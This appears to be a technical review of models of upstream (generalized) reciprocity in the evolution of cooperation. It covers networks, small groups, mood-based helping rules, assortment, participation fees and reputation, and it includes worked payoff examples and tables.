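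The two rules can look alike in the field, because an animal that has received much help from its group has usually received some from its current partner. One way to distinguish them is to see which kind of help better predicts the animal's behaviour. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* applies this test to superb starlings. The help a bird had received from a particular partner strongly predicted its help to that partner. The total help it had received from the group added little to the prediction. The estimated effect of group help was 0.20, against 1.20 for the partner's help, and was not clearly different from zero. These starlings were therefore not following the upstream rule at the level of the group.

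### Linking helpers to helpers

In all these models, players cannot choose their neighbours, and helpers start out scattered at random or gathered on one side of a border. Chiang and Takahashi studied networks in which similar players are linked from the start, a pattern sociologists call homophily.

Each of the four types of player started on a separate square lattice, where everyone had four neighbours of their own type. Some of the ties were then moved to link players on different lattices, and the number of ties between each pair of types was varied. The population had 100 members, b was 5 and c was 3. Generous helpers in this model pass on every favour they receive, one round later. Every five rounds, each player copied the highest earner among themselves and their neighbours.

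When only generous helpers and defectors were present, defectors won on most networks. Generous helpers ended up as more than half the population only if most of their ties were to one another. A few ties to outsiders improved their result, because defectors can copy successful helpers only if they meet them. Beyond a certain point, more outside ties made it worse.

With all four types there were far too many possible networks to try, so Chiang and Takahashi searched with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and slightly alters the best candidates found so far. On the best networks it found for generous helpers, they reached about 70 per cent of the population. They kept nine tenths of their ties among themselves and moved the other tenth to passers-on, with none to defectors or spontaneous helpers. Passers-on made good neighbours because they passed help on instead of keeping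 it. They were the first to become generous helpers, and through them generous helping spread to some of the spontaneous helpers and defectors.

A benefit of 5 for a cost of 3 is a ratio of only 1.67, well below what generous helpers need on most of the other networks. They succeed partly because they always pass on the help they receive. In an isolated group of such helpers, every favour keeps being passed on and each player starts a new one every round, so the amount of help grows without limit. A defector from outside has to catch up with players whose payoffs rise every round.

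Cooperation also did better in this model when Chiang and Takahashi raised the number of neighbours from 4 to as many as 24. They explain that a player here helps one neighbour at a time, so extra ties don't require her to give more help. That can't be the full explanation, because Iwagami and Masuda's players also help one neighbour at a time and did better with fewer neighbours. Extra ties probably help here because a player's 24 neighbours are all the other members of her group of 25, so the ties lead mostly to other generous helpers and a favour still can't travel far.

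The 70 per cent also comes from a search for the network that suits generous helpers best. When Chiang and Takahashi ran the same search for the other types, passers-on reached 78 per cent, spontaneous helpers 93 per cent and defectors 99 per cent. Defectors did best when they had many ties to the other types but not to each other.

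## Small groups and remembered help

On a sparse network, a favour often comes back because it has few places to go. The same is true in a small group where anyone can help anyone else. If four people pass a favour around at random and nobody drops it, it returns to the person who started it after four steps on average, compared with 10,000 steps in a town of 10,000 people. The argument that chains fail in a large, randomly mixed population therefore doesn't apply to a small group.

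### A group of four

The example below is an original calculation for this report. Four people can help one another, with b = 10 and c = 1. Each helper starts one chain and passes every favour she receives to one of the other three people, chosen at random. A chain ends when it reaches a defector.

Suppose Ann and Ben are helpers and Cara and Dan are defectors. Ann's favour goes to Ben one time in three and otherwise goes to a defector, who ends the chain. If Ben gets it, he passes help on, with the same one-in-three chance that it reaches Ann. The average chain therefore has 1.5 acts, so two chains have three. Each chain ends with a defector, so Cara and Dan receive two of the three favours and Ann and Ben share the other. On average, each helper gains 5 points from half a favour and loses 1.5 by giving 1.5 favours, which leaves 3.5 points, while each defector earns 10.

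| Helpers in the group | A helper earns | A defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 30 |
| 4 | no limit, as chains never end | – |

If Cara now becomes a helper, she earns 17 points instead of 10, a gain of 7. But Dan, who keeps defecting, gains 20 points from her switch and now earns 30.

Whether helping pays depends on how many others help. If k of the other members are helpers in a group of N, Ann's favour comes back before it reaches a defector with probability

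k/[(N − 1)(N − k)],

and she gains by helping if this is larger than c/b. In the group of four, the probability is 1/9 with one other helper, just enough when c/b is 1/10, and 1/3 with two. In a group of ten, Ann needs at least five other helpers.

These chains never break among helpers, which makes cooperation in large groups look easier to sustain than it is. If helpers fail to pass on one favour in five, universal helping is a Nash equilibrium in groups of up to 36 when b is 10, but only up to 8 when b is 3.

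In every mixed group, though, the defectors earn more than the helpers. If the four people copy only one another, helping will tend to disappear, even though each defector might have gained by switching. The result can be different if there are many such groups and players compete across the whole population. If one group has three helpers and another has one, the four helpers earn 17, 17, 17 and −1, or 12.5 on average. The four defectors earn 30 in the first group and 3.3 each in the second, or 10 on average. Helpers therefore earn more overall, even though they earn less than the defectors in their own group. If each group had two helpers instead, helpers would average 3.5 and defectors 10.

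### Judging by the last encounter

Pfeiffer and colleagues (2005) showed in *Evolution of cooperation by generalized reciprocity* that cooperation can emerge and last in small groups whose members repeatedly play a two-person Prisoner's Dilemma with changing partners. Each player uses upstream tit-for-tat, so her choice depends only on how her last encounter went, whoever it was with.

The reason lies in how the players' moods change. Both players in an encounter decide at the same time. If Ben is willing to help and Cara isn't, he helps her and she refuses him, so next time she will help and he won't. They have swapped moods, so the group has as many willing players as before. That number falls only when a willing player meets a defector.

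If Ann is the only defector in a group of four, she can collect at most three favours, one for each player willing to help at the start. With b = 10 and c = 1, that is 30 points, however long the group stays together. As a helper, she would earn 9 points per encounter and have 36 after four. In a group of 50, a lone defector can collect up to 49 favours, and a helper would need 55 encounters to be sure of overtaking her. The same limit applies to the chains in the four-person example, because each willing player contributes one favour, which is passed on until a defector takes it.

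The next table shows how common upstream tit-for-tat must be before it spreads. It assumes that groups form at random, each player has about 100 encounters, and everyone in the population competes with everyone else. Again, b is 10 and c is 1.

| Group size | Share of upstream tit-for-tat needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 6 | 21% |
| 10 | 39% |

When groups form at random, helpers and defectors start with equally helpful companions. A helper can earn more than a defector only because her companions keep helping after she has helped them. That happens mainly in groups without defectors, which are rare when groups are large and helpers are few.

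Below these shares, upstream tit-for-tat can spread only by chance. A player who lands among defectors helps once, meets a refusal and stops, so she loses only 1 point, while an unconditional helper would lose 100 over the same number of encounters. Chance can therefore raise the strategy to 3 per cent of a modest population fairly easily, but is much less likely to raise it to 39 per cent. Huszár and Barta (2010), in *A belső állapot szerepe a kooperáció evolúciójában* ("The role of internal state in the evolution of cooperation"), report that earlier theory had found cooperation only in groups of two to four. The arithmetic suggests that cooperation could last in much larger groups than those in which it is likely to begin.

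The table assumes that players compete across many groups. In Pal and colleagues' simulations, where upstream reciprocity did badly, players instead copy members of the same population they play with. An upstream reciprocator can't single out a defector, so a defector in that population never earns less than the reciprocators around her.

The formulas of Pal and colleagues still show that helping is much easier to sustain in a small group. In their endless game with b = 5 and c = 1, the limit on forgiveness rises from about 7.5 per cent of refusals in a population of 50 to 57 per cent in a group of four. Among strategies whose chances of helping after a favour and after a refusal are picked at random, about one in six makes helping the best reply in the group of four, compared with about one in 350 in the population of 50.

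### Leaving after a refusal

In a fixed group, a player who has just met a defector defects against her next partner. In 2005, Ian Hamilton and Michael Taborsky modelled what happens when players can leave the group instead. According to Huszár and Barta, the decisions to cooperate and to leave evolve simultaneously but independently in this model, and upstream reciprocity can then support cooperation.

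A refusal has different consequences when players can leave their group. In the fixed group of four, Ann's companions end up refusing one another for the rest of their time together. If Ben leaves after he is first refused and offers help again in his new group, he has another chance. Suppose one group in four consists entirely of helpers and the others entirely of defectors. With c = 1 and no charge for moving, Ben loses an average of 3 points on unsuccessful moves before he reaches a group where he earns 9 points per encounter. His leaving also helps his old group, because if he had stayed, he would have passed the refusal on to Cara or Dan.

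Defectors can move too. Once Ann has used up the goodwill in one group, she does better to look for another, where three fresh helpers are worth up to 30 points to her. So movement protects helpers only if they gain more from it than defectors do. This might happen if moving is dangerous, because a helper who has found a good group can stay there, while a defector has to keep moving. If moving is very dangerous, helpers may do better to stay where they are and refuse to help.

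### A rule based on mood

The best-known claim that upstream reciprocity can work in large groups comes from a model that Zoltán Barta and colleagues published in 2011. It starts from the idea that animals may find it too hard to keep track of partners, since even people in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments sometimes forget what a partner did. Becoming more or less helpful after a good or bad experience might take only a change of mood or hormone level.

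Huszár and Barta describe the same model in detail and call the behaviour "blind reciprocity". Each player has a current willingness to help, and helps whenever it is above 0.5. Three inherited traits, each between 0 and 1, determine it:

- the willingness a player starts with
- the amount by which it rises when somebody helps her
- the amount by which it falls when somebody refuses her.

Suppose Ben starts at 0.6 and the other two traits are both 0.4. At first he helps. If Ann then refuses him, his willingness falls to 0.2 and he refuses whoever asks next. If Cara then helps him, his willingness returns to 0.6 and he helps again. If the decrease were only 0.03, he would keep helping after three refusals in a row and stop after the fourth.

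At the start of each generation, the model divides the population into groups at random. In each interaction, chance picks one member who needs help and another who can give it, with b = 3 and c = 1. Giving or refusing help changes only the recipient's willingness to help. Players who have earned more are more likely to have offspring, and those who have earned little have none. Offspring inherit a mixture of both parents' traits, sometimes with mutations, and randomly fill the places of the 10 per cent of the population that die in each generation. Huszár and Barta argue that selection between relatives or between lasting groups can't explain the result, because the groups form anew each generation.

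Everyone starts with all three traits at zero, so nobody helps at first. This lasts for many generations, until the number of helping acts suddenly rises and remains high. The players who have evolved by then start out willing to help, stop after a single refusal and start again when somebody helps them. Huszár and Barta report that this rule can be evolutionarily stable and that it evolves under a wide range of conditions, including large groups and few interactions.

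This result is stronger than most others on upstream reciprocity because cooperation evolves from nothing in small steps, without spatial structure, a network or any memory of partners. Mutation also constantly introduces defectors, so the result does not depend on leaving them out.

### How many interactions a large group needs

How far the result contradicts the large-population proof depends on what counts as few interactions. Utkovski and colleagues give the condition from the 2011 model as

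b/c > (v + n²)/(v − n²),

where n is the size of the group and v the number of interactions. So v must be above n² however large the benefit is. With b = 3 and c = 1, v must be above 2n². If v counts all the interactions in the group, which fits the way the model works, the requirements are as follows.

| Group size | Interactions needed in the group | Times each player is asked for help | Times each pair meets |
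|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 200 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 100 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 200 | 4.0 |

The square arises because a player who stops after one refusal and starts again after one favour in effect copies the attitude of whoever she last depended on. Suppose Ann is the only defector. Ben's attitude can be traced back through the person he copied it from, the person they copied it from, and so on. Ben needs help in one interaction out of n, and he then depends on Ann one time in n − 1. Tracing his attitude back therefore leads to Ann after n(n − 1) interactions on average, which is 12 in a group of four and 9,900 in a group of a hundred. Until roughly that many interactions have taken place, most of the group is still willing to help her.

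The same reasoning gives a rough check on the formula. With b = 3 and c = 1, a lone defector would do better by helping when v exceeds about 0.9n². This threshold is less than half the one in the published condition, but both grow with the square of the group size.

Cooperation in large groups is therefore possible in this model, but only if the number of interactions per player grows in proportion to group size. If each player is asked for help 20 times in a lifetime, b = 3 and c = 1 will support cooperation in a group of up to about ten, but not in a group of a hundred. The condition fails in a very large population if each player has a fixed number of encounters, which is consistent with the large-population proof.

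The amount of repeated contact is also close to what direct reciprocity needs. Four meetings per pair give each animal about two chances to help the other, while two tit-for-tat players with the same payoffs need an average of 1.5 rounds. An animal using the mood rule doesn't have to keep track of its partners, but it still has to keep meeting the same companions.

### Memory, group structure or luck

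The players who evolve hardly use their inner state to add up experience. One refusal is enough to stop them from helping, so they behave much like players who remember only their last encounter. The state matters mainly because it persists until the next experience. After receiving a favour, Ben may help three people in a row or nobody before he next needs help. On average he is asked once, so in a group without defectors a favour leads to one more favour on average, as it does when helpers pass on every favour they receive.

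The group matters more, because it keeps the same players together long enough for Ann's refusals to eventually reduce the help she receives. Players compete across the whole population. In a group that Ann has ruined, she may well have earned more than her companions, but all of them fall behind players in groups where help never stopped. Random regrouping removes the effects of kinship, as Huszár and Barta say, but players can still get help back within their lifetimes, and this return makes helping worthwhile.

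Cooperation seems to start by chance. While nobody helps, selection can't act on a player's response to being helped, so that response can drift to any value. The starting willingness to help can also drift, as long as it stays below 0.5. Eventually, enough members of one group may happen to start above 0.5 and respond to help with help. Huszár and Barta describe strong selection for a high starting willingness once players return favours and respond to refusals by refusing. This account fits the long wait and then sudden rise in cooperation.

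Chance could also destroy cooperation later. Where everyone helps, a player who would tolerate refusals does as well as one who wouldn't, so tolerant players could become common by luck and leave the group open to defectors. Huszár and Barta argue that variation in the population prevents this, because a few defectors are always present and players who keep helping them do worse, which keeps the response to refusals under selection.

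Pal and colleagues found that variation protects cooperation in their model too. In simulations of very long games, players sometimes tried a random strategy instead of copying another player. When they did so about one time in ten, cooperation became common and hard to displace. When random strategies were much rarer or much more common, the cooperation rate was only about 50 per cent. But the cooperators who did well at the middle rate were direct reciprocators. Huszár and Barta's players can't repay a particular partner, so their result doesn't show whether the mood rule would survive competition from direct reciprocators.

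Pal and colleagues make this objection to supporting mechanisms in general. They write that if something about the setting favours upstream reciprocity, it isn't clear why it wouldn't favour direct reciprocity just as much. The usual answer is that recognising and remembering partners is demanding. Pal and colleagues leave these demands out of their model but doubt that adding them would help. They expect that players would then be even more likely to end up with the upstream rule and use it to defect. However, their players compete within a single population, and the groups in Barta's model give upstream reciprocity better conditions. The argument about recognition and memory may therefore be sounder for animals in small, stable groups than it looks in Pal and colleagues' simulations.

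### Longer memories

Later models let experience accumulate. In the model of Utkovski and colleagues, a player's probability of helping rises with her accumulated points along an S-shaped curve. A player who keeps losing points becomes less and less willing to help until her losses stop, so nobody can exploit her forever, even though she does not know who caused the losses.

This protection depends on a perfect memory. Utkovski and colleagues also let old experience fade by multiplying the previous total by a number r in each round. With r below 1, a player can keep losing points indefinitely if b/c is small and many people ask her for help. For example, with r = 0.9 and the simplest version of the curve, she might settle at helping 30 per cent of the time and lose about 0.085 points a round. Because her past losses fade, her total never falls far enough to stop her from helping. With r at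 zero, a very steep curve and only two players, the rule becomes ordinary tit-for-tat.

A long memory does much more to protect a player from losses than to make defection unprofitable. In a group of 101, suppose everyone asks one random member for help in each round, with b = 3 and c = 1. If 66 members always defect, each of the 35 helpers still gains 0.02 points per round on average. Her total keeps rising, so in the long run she helps everyone who asks, and each defector earns an average of 1.05 points per round. The players in Barta's model would soon stop helping in this group because they react to a single refusal.

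If these types competed, the defectors would win easily. The 2011 simulation that Utkovski and colleagues cite doesn't support their assumption that the rule has already evolved, because the players in that simulation evolved a different rule, a quick response to refusals. A player who responds only to her lifetime total is much easier to exploit.

*The Role of Multiplex Network Structure in Cooperation through Generalized Reciprocity* (2018) extends the approach to people with several kinds of relationship, such as work and friendship, each with its own network. Players base their help on how well they are doing and may be present in different networks at different times. Their help becomes concentrated in the network where most of their cooperative neighbours are also present, even though they don't keep track of who helped them. This model also assumes that players already follow the rule.

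More recent work has mostly turned to other ways of supporting cooperation. Dubey and Chakraborty still list small groups among the places where upstream reciprocity can emerge, but they study how it fares alongside reputation. Sasaki and colleagues also add reputation to the upstream rule, and they vary both group size and the mental effort a strategy requires. They begin by observing that cooperation tends to weaken as real groups grow and people have fewer chances to help the same companions again.

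## What the working cases share, and the cost of taking part

Upstream reciprocity can last in small rings, among people who often repay favours, on some networks and in small groups that stay together. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) argue in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* that whenever costly helping evolves, it is because helpers receive more help than defectors do. They split a player's payoff into the part that comes from her own behaviour and the part that comes from other people's. In the donation game, a helper's own acts bring her only costs, so the extra help she receives from others has to cover them.

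The extra help can come from altruists of a different kind. Fletcher and Doebeli imagine two different bacterial genes, each of which makes its carriers release a useful enzyme at some loss to themselves. An experimenter always pairs a carrier of one gene with a carrier of the other, and pairs the remaining bacteria, which release nothing, with each other. No carrier helps another carrier of its own gene, yet both genes spread, because carriers get the enzyme from their partners and the other bacteria get none.

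This account does little more than tally who receives help, so it can't predict where cooperation will survive. Fletcher and Doebeli themselves say the real problem is finding out what brings help to the helpers. The account also assumes that a type spreads according to its average payoff, but in Iwagami and Masuda's run with well-connected hubs, generous helpers took over while earning less on average than defectors, because players copied their richest neighbour.

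### Assortment

The simplest way to give helpers more help is to assume that like meets like. The assortment σ measures how strongly this happens, from 0 (random meetings) to 1 (complete sorting). If a share x of the population are helpers, the chance that a helper's partner is also a helper is

σ + (1 − σ)x.

You can picture this as a fraction σ of meetings arranged between players of the same type and the rest left to chance. A defector meets a helper with probability (1 − σ)x, so the helper's chance is higher by exactly σ, whatever x is. If everyone has one chance to help and one chance to receive help per round, a helper receives σ more acts than a defector, worth σb, and pays c. She earns more if

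σ > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, σ must exceed one third. Biologists know this condition as Hamilton's rule, with σ in place of relatedness. Full siblings, with a relatedness of one half, would meet it here, but half-siblings, with one quarter, would not. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* attributes the rule to W. D. Hamilton and describes the assortment model of Ilan Eshel and Luca Cavalli-Sforza as closely related.

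Peña and colleagues used the same σ in the chain model and got the same threshold. The next table covers generous helpers with p = 0.8 in a population split evenly between them and defectors.

| σ | Acts a helper gives | Acts a helper receives | Acts a defector receives | A helper earns | A defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.92 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 2.31 |
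| 1/3 | 2.14 | 1.43 | 0.71 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.88 | 0.63 | 3.13 | 1.88 |

Sorting makes chains longer, because more recipients are helpers, and keeps more of the help among helpers. Peña and colleagues find that, for any two types, the one with the higher cooperativity takes over if σ is above c/b and disappears if σ is below it, whatever their starting shares.

### Assortment and repayment compared

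The threshold for σ has the same form as the one for repayment, where the return probability r had to exceed c/b. Both σ and r measure how much extra help comes with each act of helping, and that extra help has to cover the cost of the act.

Only reciprocators repay, so at r = 0.5 they must make up half the population before they can spread. With σ above c/b, even very rare helpers spread, because σ by definition guarantees that they meet their own kind often enough. That is a strong assumption, since if helpers are one in a million and σ is 0.5, something has to keep bringing those few together.

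Family life is the most obvious way for helpers to end up together, since the young often settle near their parents. But Rankin and Taborsky point out that helpers will then compete with their helpful neighbours for food and nest sites, which can cancel the advantage. Helping does better if animals help each other while young and then scatter before they compete. Helpers could also recognise one another by a visible mark, but this tends to fail when cheats acquire the mark and don't help.

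Assortment and repayment also give Ann different incentives. If people repay favours, she loses the repayments when she stops helping. But if she receives help only because helpful relatives live nearby, she can stop helping and still receive about as much. When σ is above c/b, a helping gene or habit outcompetes defection, but this doesn't necessarily make helping Ann's best choice, and universal helping may not be a Nash equilibrium.

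### Does passing help on create assortment?

In the model with a fixed σ, passing help on doesn't change the threshold, which is the same for generous helpers as for spontaneous helpers, who never pass anything on. It only magnifies the helpers' lead or deficit. In the half-and-half population, it raises their lead from 0.5 to 1.25 points when σ is 0.5 and increases their deficit from 0.4 to 0.77 when σ is 0.2.

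Ordinary tit-for-tat does better because, as Fletcher and Doebeli note, it creates assortment even when partners meet at random. It draws repeated help from other cooperators and withdraws help from defectors. Suppose pairs play two rounds on average and half the population plays tit-for-tat. On average, a tit-for-tat player then receives 1 act of help and gives 1.5, while a defector receives only 0.5. With b = 3 and c = 1, the extra half act is worth 1.5 points, which exactly offsets the 1.5 points the tit-for-tat player gives up by helping. Upstream reciprocity creates no such assortment in a large mixed population.

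Peña and colleagues count the random formation of small groups among the outside sources of assortment, which seems to give the upstream rule slightly too little credit. Random formation doesn't sort anyone, and unconditional helpers would always lose to defectors in such groups. Upstream tit-for-tat can win there because a defector's refusals eventually reduce the help she receives. So the rule does create assortment in small groups, though only because the same few people keep interacting. The dolphin model of van Doorn and Taborsky is similar, since its helpers gain only when chains of help return to them.

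### Competing with people who always help

Rankin and Taborsky showed that upstream reciprocators in a well-mixed population can't withstand both defectors and players who always help. The reciprocators in their model help in the first round with a fixed probability a and follow the upstream rule after that.

With assortment, reciprocators can keep defectors out of the donation game if σ is above c/b, but they can keep unconditional helpers out only if σ is below c/b, so no value of σ keeps out both. When σ is above c/b, helping raises a player's net payoff, so a player who always helps does better than one who stops after a refusal. When σ is below c/b, refusing raises the net payoff, so defectors do better than reciprocators because they refuse more often. Strict upstream tit-for-tat, with a = 1, only ties with unconditional helping when there are no defectors.

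When σ is above c/b, cooperation is safe but the upstream rule disappears. Enough sorting to protect the rule from defectors also lets unconditional helpers resist them, so the rule isn't needed to sustain cooperation.

Rankin and Taborsky did find stable upstream reciprocity when mutual help has diminishing returns, as when two lookouts spot fewer than twice as many predators as one. They note that the payoffs in Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton's 1981 study of tit-for-tat have this property. In that study, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. Helping a defector loses the helper 1 point and gives the defector 4. If these effects simply added up, two players who helped each other would each gain 3 points, but they gain only 2. With these payoffs and a = 0.5, Rankin and Taborsky's conditions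 make upstream reciprocity stable against both rivals if σ is between 0.375 and 0.5. But a population of such reciprocators helps only half the time, because refusals from the first round are passed on for just as long as favours are.

In the snowdrift game, suppose getting home is worth 2 and clearing the snow costs 1, or 0.5 each if both drivers dig. Without assortment, reciprocators must dig in the first round with a probability below two thirds to resist defectors, but above two thirds to resist unconditional diggers. Assortment moves these limits apart, so that at σ = 0.2 any probability between 0.73 and 0.93 meets both conditions. Rankin and Taborsky treat the probability as fixed, so their result doesn't show that selection would bring it into this range.

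### A fee for taking part

Peña and colleagues instead object that cooperative players in Nowak and Roch's chain model play more often. In the half-and-half population with σ = 0.5, a generous helper gives 2.5 acts per time step and receives 1.88, so she takes part in 4.38 games, while a defector takes part in 0.63. This makes it hard to tell whether helpers win because they do well in each game or because they play about seven times as many. The model also deducts nothing from players' payoffs for taking part in the extra games.

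To find out, Peña and colleagues charge both the giver and the recipient a fee d whenever help changes hands. An act now costs the giver c + d and is worth b − d to the recipient, so the condition becomes

σ > (c + d)/(b − d).

With b = 3 and c = 1, a fee of 0.5 raises the required σ from 0.33 to 0.6. At σ = 0.5, the fee cuts the generous helpers' score in the example from 3.13 points to 0.94 and the defectors' score from 1.88 to 1.56, so the defectors now score higher. The same fee also raises the return probability needed for direct reciprocity to 0.6.

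A player who receives a favour and passes it on pays the fee twice and gains b − c − 2d. This is negative when d exceeds (b − c)/2, which is 1 in the example. Above that threshold, no amount of sorting can sustain helping, because each extra link in a chain leaves the players worse off overall.

On an endless line, (b − d)/(c + d) must exceed the threshold that applied to b/c when taking part was free. Peña and colleagues simulated other networks of 10,000 players and found that the same adjustment approximately predicts the results. The table gives the benefit that generous helpers with p = 0.8 need against defectors when c is 1. The last row gives the benefit at which passing a favour on breaks even.

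| Network | No fee | Fee of 0.5 | Fee of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless line, weak selection | 2.12 | 3.68 | 5.24 |
| Ring with two neighbours each | 2.95 | 4.93 | 6.90 |
| Ring with eight neighbours each | 4.01 | 6.52 | 9.02 |
| Scale-free network | 1.17 | 2.26 | 3.34 |
| Break-even benefit | 1 | 2 | 3 |

On scale-free networks, cooperation can succeed at benefits close to break-even, whatever the fee, because even small gains per favour add up to a large total at the hubs. Peña and colleagues contrast this with Masuda's 2007 finding that fees remove the advantage of such networks in games without upstream reciprocity. On regular random networks, defectors won at every benefit and fee tested. When all four types of player competed, a fee of 1 also let defectors win on scale-free networks at very low benefits.

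A defender of the chain model can reply that b and c should have included the fee d from the start. If c already covers the giver's time and b is the recipient's benefit minus her own trouble, then d is zero and the old thresholds still hold. The limit at (b − c)/2 then only means that the benefit of help must exceed its cost, which every model of the donation game assumes.

The reply is sound, but it leaves a problem for comparisons between models. In Rankin and Taborsky's model, everyone plays equally often, whether or not they help, so a fee takes the same amount from everybody and doesn't change how helpers do relative to defectors. In the chain model, the fee falls mainly on helpers. The right version depends on what the fee represents. If it represents the effort of being available, such as going to the market or joining the group, defectors bear it too and it cancels out. If it represents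 the trouble involved in the favour itself, it falls mostly on helpers.

### Points per game

Peña and colleagues also consider what happens if players compare average earnings per game instead of totals. Upstream reciprocity then cannot succeed. A defector in the chain model plays only when somebody helps him, so he averages b, the highest possible score. In the example with σ = 0.5 and no fee, defectors average 3 points per game and generous helpers 0.71, although the helpers earn more in total.

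Peña and colleagues justify this measure by suggesting that imitators look at how a typical encounter turns out. That could be true of people who see each other only occasionally. It is a poor measure of biological success, because an animal needs enough food in total to raise its young, however much it gets per meal. A total is the better guide when extra encounters take little time or effort, and an average makes more sense when everyone has time for only a fixed number.

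The result also depends on what counts as a game. In the chain model, a defector's decision to keep a favour, or not to start a chain when it is his turn, doesn't count as one. If every such decision did count, generous helpers would still average less than defectors at σ = 0.5 (0.66 points per game against 0.83), but more at σ = 0.9 (0.86 against 0.44). Judging strategies by their average points per game would then make cooperation harder but not impossible.

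### Chains that carry only help

Peña and colleagues' second objection, which follows from the uncounted decisions, is that the chain model leaves out refusals. A person who doesn't help stays out of the game, so nobody experiences a refusal or can pass one on, as players do under upstream tit-for-tat. Peña and colleagues regard this omission as fundamental, and Rankin and Taborsky also mention it as a limitation of Nowak and Roch's model.

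The omission changes how upstream reciprocity fares against people who help unconditionally, but not the threshold against defectors, which is σ > c/b in both kinds of model. In the chain model, generous helpers displace spontaneous helpers when σ is above c/b, while in Rankin and Taborsky's model unconditional helpers displace reciprocators. In both cases, the type that gives more wins. Receiving a favour in the chain model prompts an extra act of help, whereas meeting a refusal in Rankin and Taborsky's model cancels an act that would otherwise have taken place. Upstream reciprocity thus succeeds in the chain model because it makes people more generous than the alternatives do.

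People seem to pass on bad treatment. Umetani, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity*, gave 437 participants 100 yen each and told them that another player had taken all, half or none of it. Participants could then take money from a third person, and they took least when they had lost nothing. Whether the first player or chance had set the amount made no detectable difference. Taking money is harsher than withholding a favour, though, so the experiment doesn't show that people would react as strongly to a refusal to help.

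The best defence of the chain model is that people in real life can decline to start a chain, often without anyone noticing. On most days no stranger pays for your coffee, and you don't treat that as a refusal or punish the next customer for it. Likewise, if a borrower in Franklin's chain keeps the money, the man he might have helped never learns there was any to pass on. For unexpected favours like these, a model in which people pass on help but not refusals seems reasonable.

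It is much less reasonable when someone asks for help or has good reason to expect it. If a neighbour refuses your request, you may well be less obliging to the next person who asks you for something. Holding a door can be either kind of case. If the person ahead is too far away to hold it for you, you don't mind, but if he lets it swing shut in your face, you may not feel like holding it for anyone else.

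## Adding reputation

Unlike upstream reciprocators, people who consult records can single out defectors. So if some people decide whom to help by reputation, helpers receive more help than defectors, even in a large mixed population.

Only a few people need to help based on reputation for a good reputation to cover the cost of helping. If one person in ten does so and knows everyone's record, then with b = 10 and c = 1, a player with a good reputation receives 1 point more per round than a player with a bad one, which equals the cost of one act of help. Upstream reciprocators earn good reputations by helping, so reputation might sustain them. But they could survive this way without adding anything to cooperation, by relying on help from the people who check reputations.

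### Three types in a mixed population

Dubey and Chakraborty add downstream reciprocators to their model of upstream reciprocators and defectors. At any moment, a fraction h of the upstream reciprocators feel grateful and help whoever they meet. Downstream reciprocators help only people with a good reputation. A fraction g of upstream reciprocators and a fraction g′ of downstream reciprocators have a good reputation, while defectors always have a bad one. The table shows what the player on the left earns from one meeting. The numbers in brackets are for b = 10, c = 1, h = 0.7, g = 0.8 and g′ = 0.3.

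| | Meets upstream reciprocator | Meets downstream reciprocator | Meets defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream reciprocator | h(b − c) (6.3) | gb − hc (7.3) | −hc (−0.7) |
| Downstream reciprocator | hb − gc (6.2) | g′(b − c) (2.7) | 0 (0) |
| Defector | hb (7) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

Without downstream reciprocators, upstream reciprocators still earn hc less than defectors whatever the population's mix. They decline at a rate proportional to hc, so they disappear sooner when they are more grateful.

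If a share y of the population are downstream reciprocators, upstream reciprocators receive gby more than defectors do, and they do better than defectors if

y > hc/(gb).

In the example this is only about 9 per cent. All three types earn the same when downstream reciprocators are at exactly this share and upstream reciprocators make up

hg′(b − c)/(g²b)

of the population. For the three to coexist, these two shares must add up to less than 1. Here they come to 9 and 30 per cent, which leaves 62 per cent defectors.

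The types keep one another in check. Defectors exploit upstream reciprocators, and downstream reciprocators do better than defectors because they help one another and refuse to help defectors. In the example, upstream reciprocators do better than downstream reciprocators, who lose their good reputations by refusing to help people.

This last step can fail if g′(b − c) is larger than gb − hc, because downstream reciprocators, once established, can then keep upstream reciprocators out. With h = 0.5, g = 0.4 and g′ = 0.9, downstream reciprocators take over and no balance of the three types exists. With h = 0.2, g = 0.8 and g′ = 1, either outcome is possible, depending on the starting shares.

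With these payoffs and no mutation, the balance is stable only if h is larger than g. Otherwise the three shares swing more and more widely, though a little mutation, which Dubey and Chakraborty include, can damp the swings. If a good name means having helped last time, g should be about equal to h, which puts the balance on the borderline between stable and unstable.

In the first example, upstream reciprocators perform about 90 per cent of all acts of help, and everyone earns about 2.1 points per meeting. But if you remove them, downstream reciprocators drive out the defectors and earn 2.7 each, and probably more, because with no defectors left to refuse, more of them would have good reputations. In the example with two possible outcomes, everyone earns about 0.6 points when the three types coexist and 9 when downstream reciprocators are the only type left. So upstream reciprocators supply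 nearly all the help in these mixtures, but much of it goes to defectors and allows them to survive.

### Clean slates and long memories

That model fixes the fractions h, g and g′, but Dubey and Chakraborty also simulated finite networks in which gratitude and reputation change with every act. An upstream reciprocator becomes grateful after one favour and ungrateful after one refusal. A player who helps gets a good reputation, and a player who refuses gets a bad one, even if she refused a defector. Everyone has the same number of neighbours, chosen at random, and each pair of neighbours meets about once per generation, so players have little chance to repay a helper by accident.

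They compared three ways of moving from one generation to the next. In the first, the whole population is replaced at once, and everyone starts out grateful and with a good reputation. In the second, only about a tenth of the players reconsider their strategy, but everyone's gratitude and reputation are still reset to that starting state. In the third, a tenth reconsider and only the newcomers are reset. The table shows the number of neighbours per player at which upstream reciprocators had their largest share in a population of 150.

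| Who is replaced | Who gets a clean slate | Best number of neighbours without downstream reciprocators | Best number with them | Effect of downstream reciprocators on upstream reciprocators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Everyone | 3 | 4 | More of them |
| About a tenth | Everyone | 2 | About 5 | More of them |
| About a tenth | Newcomers | 3 | 3 | Fewer of them |

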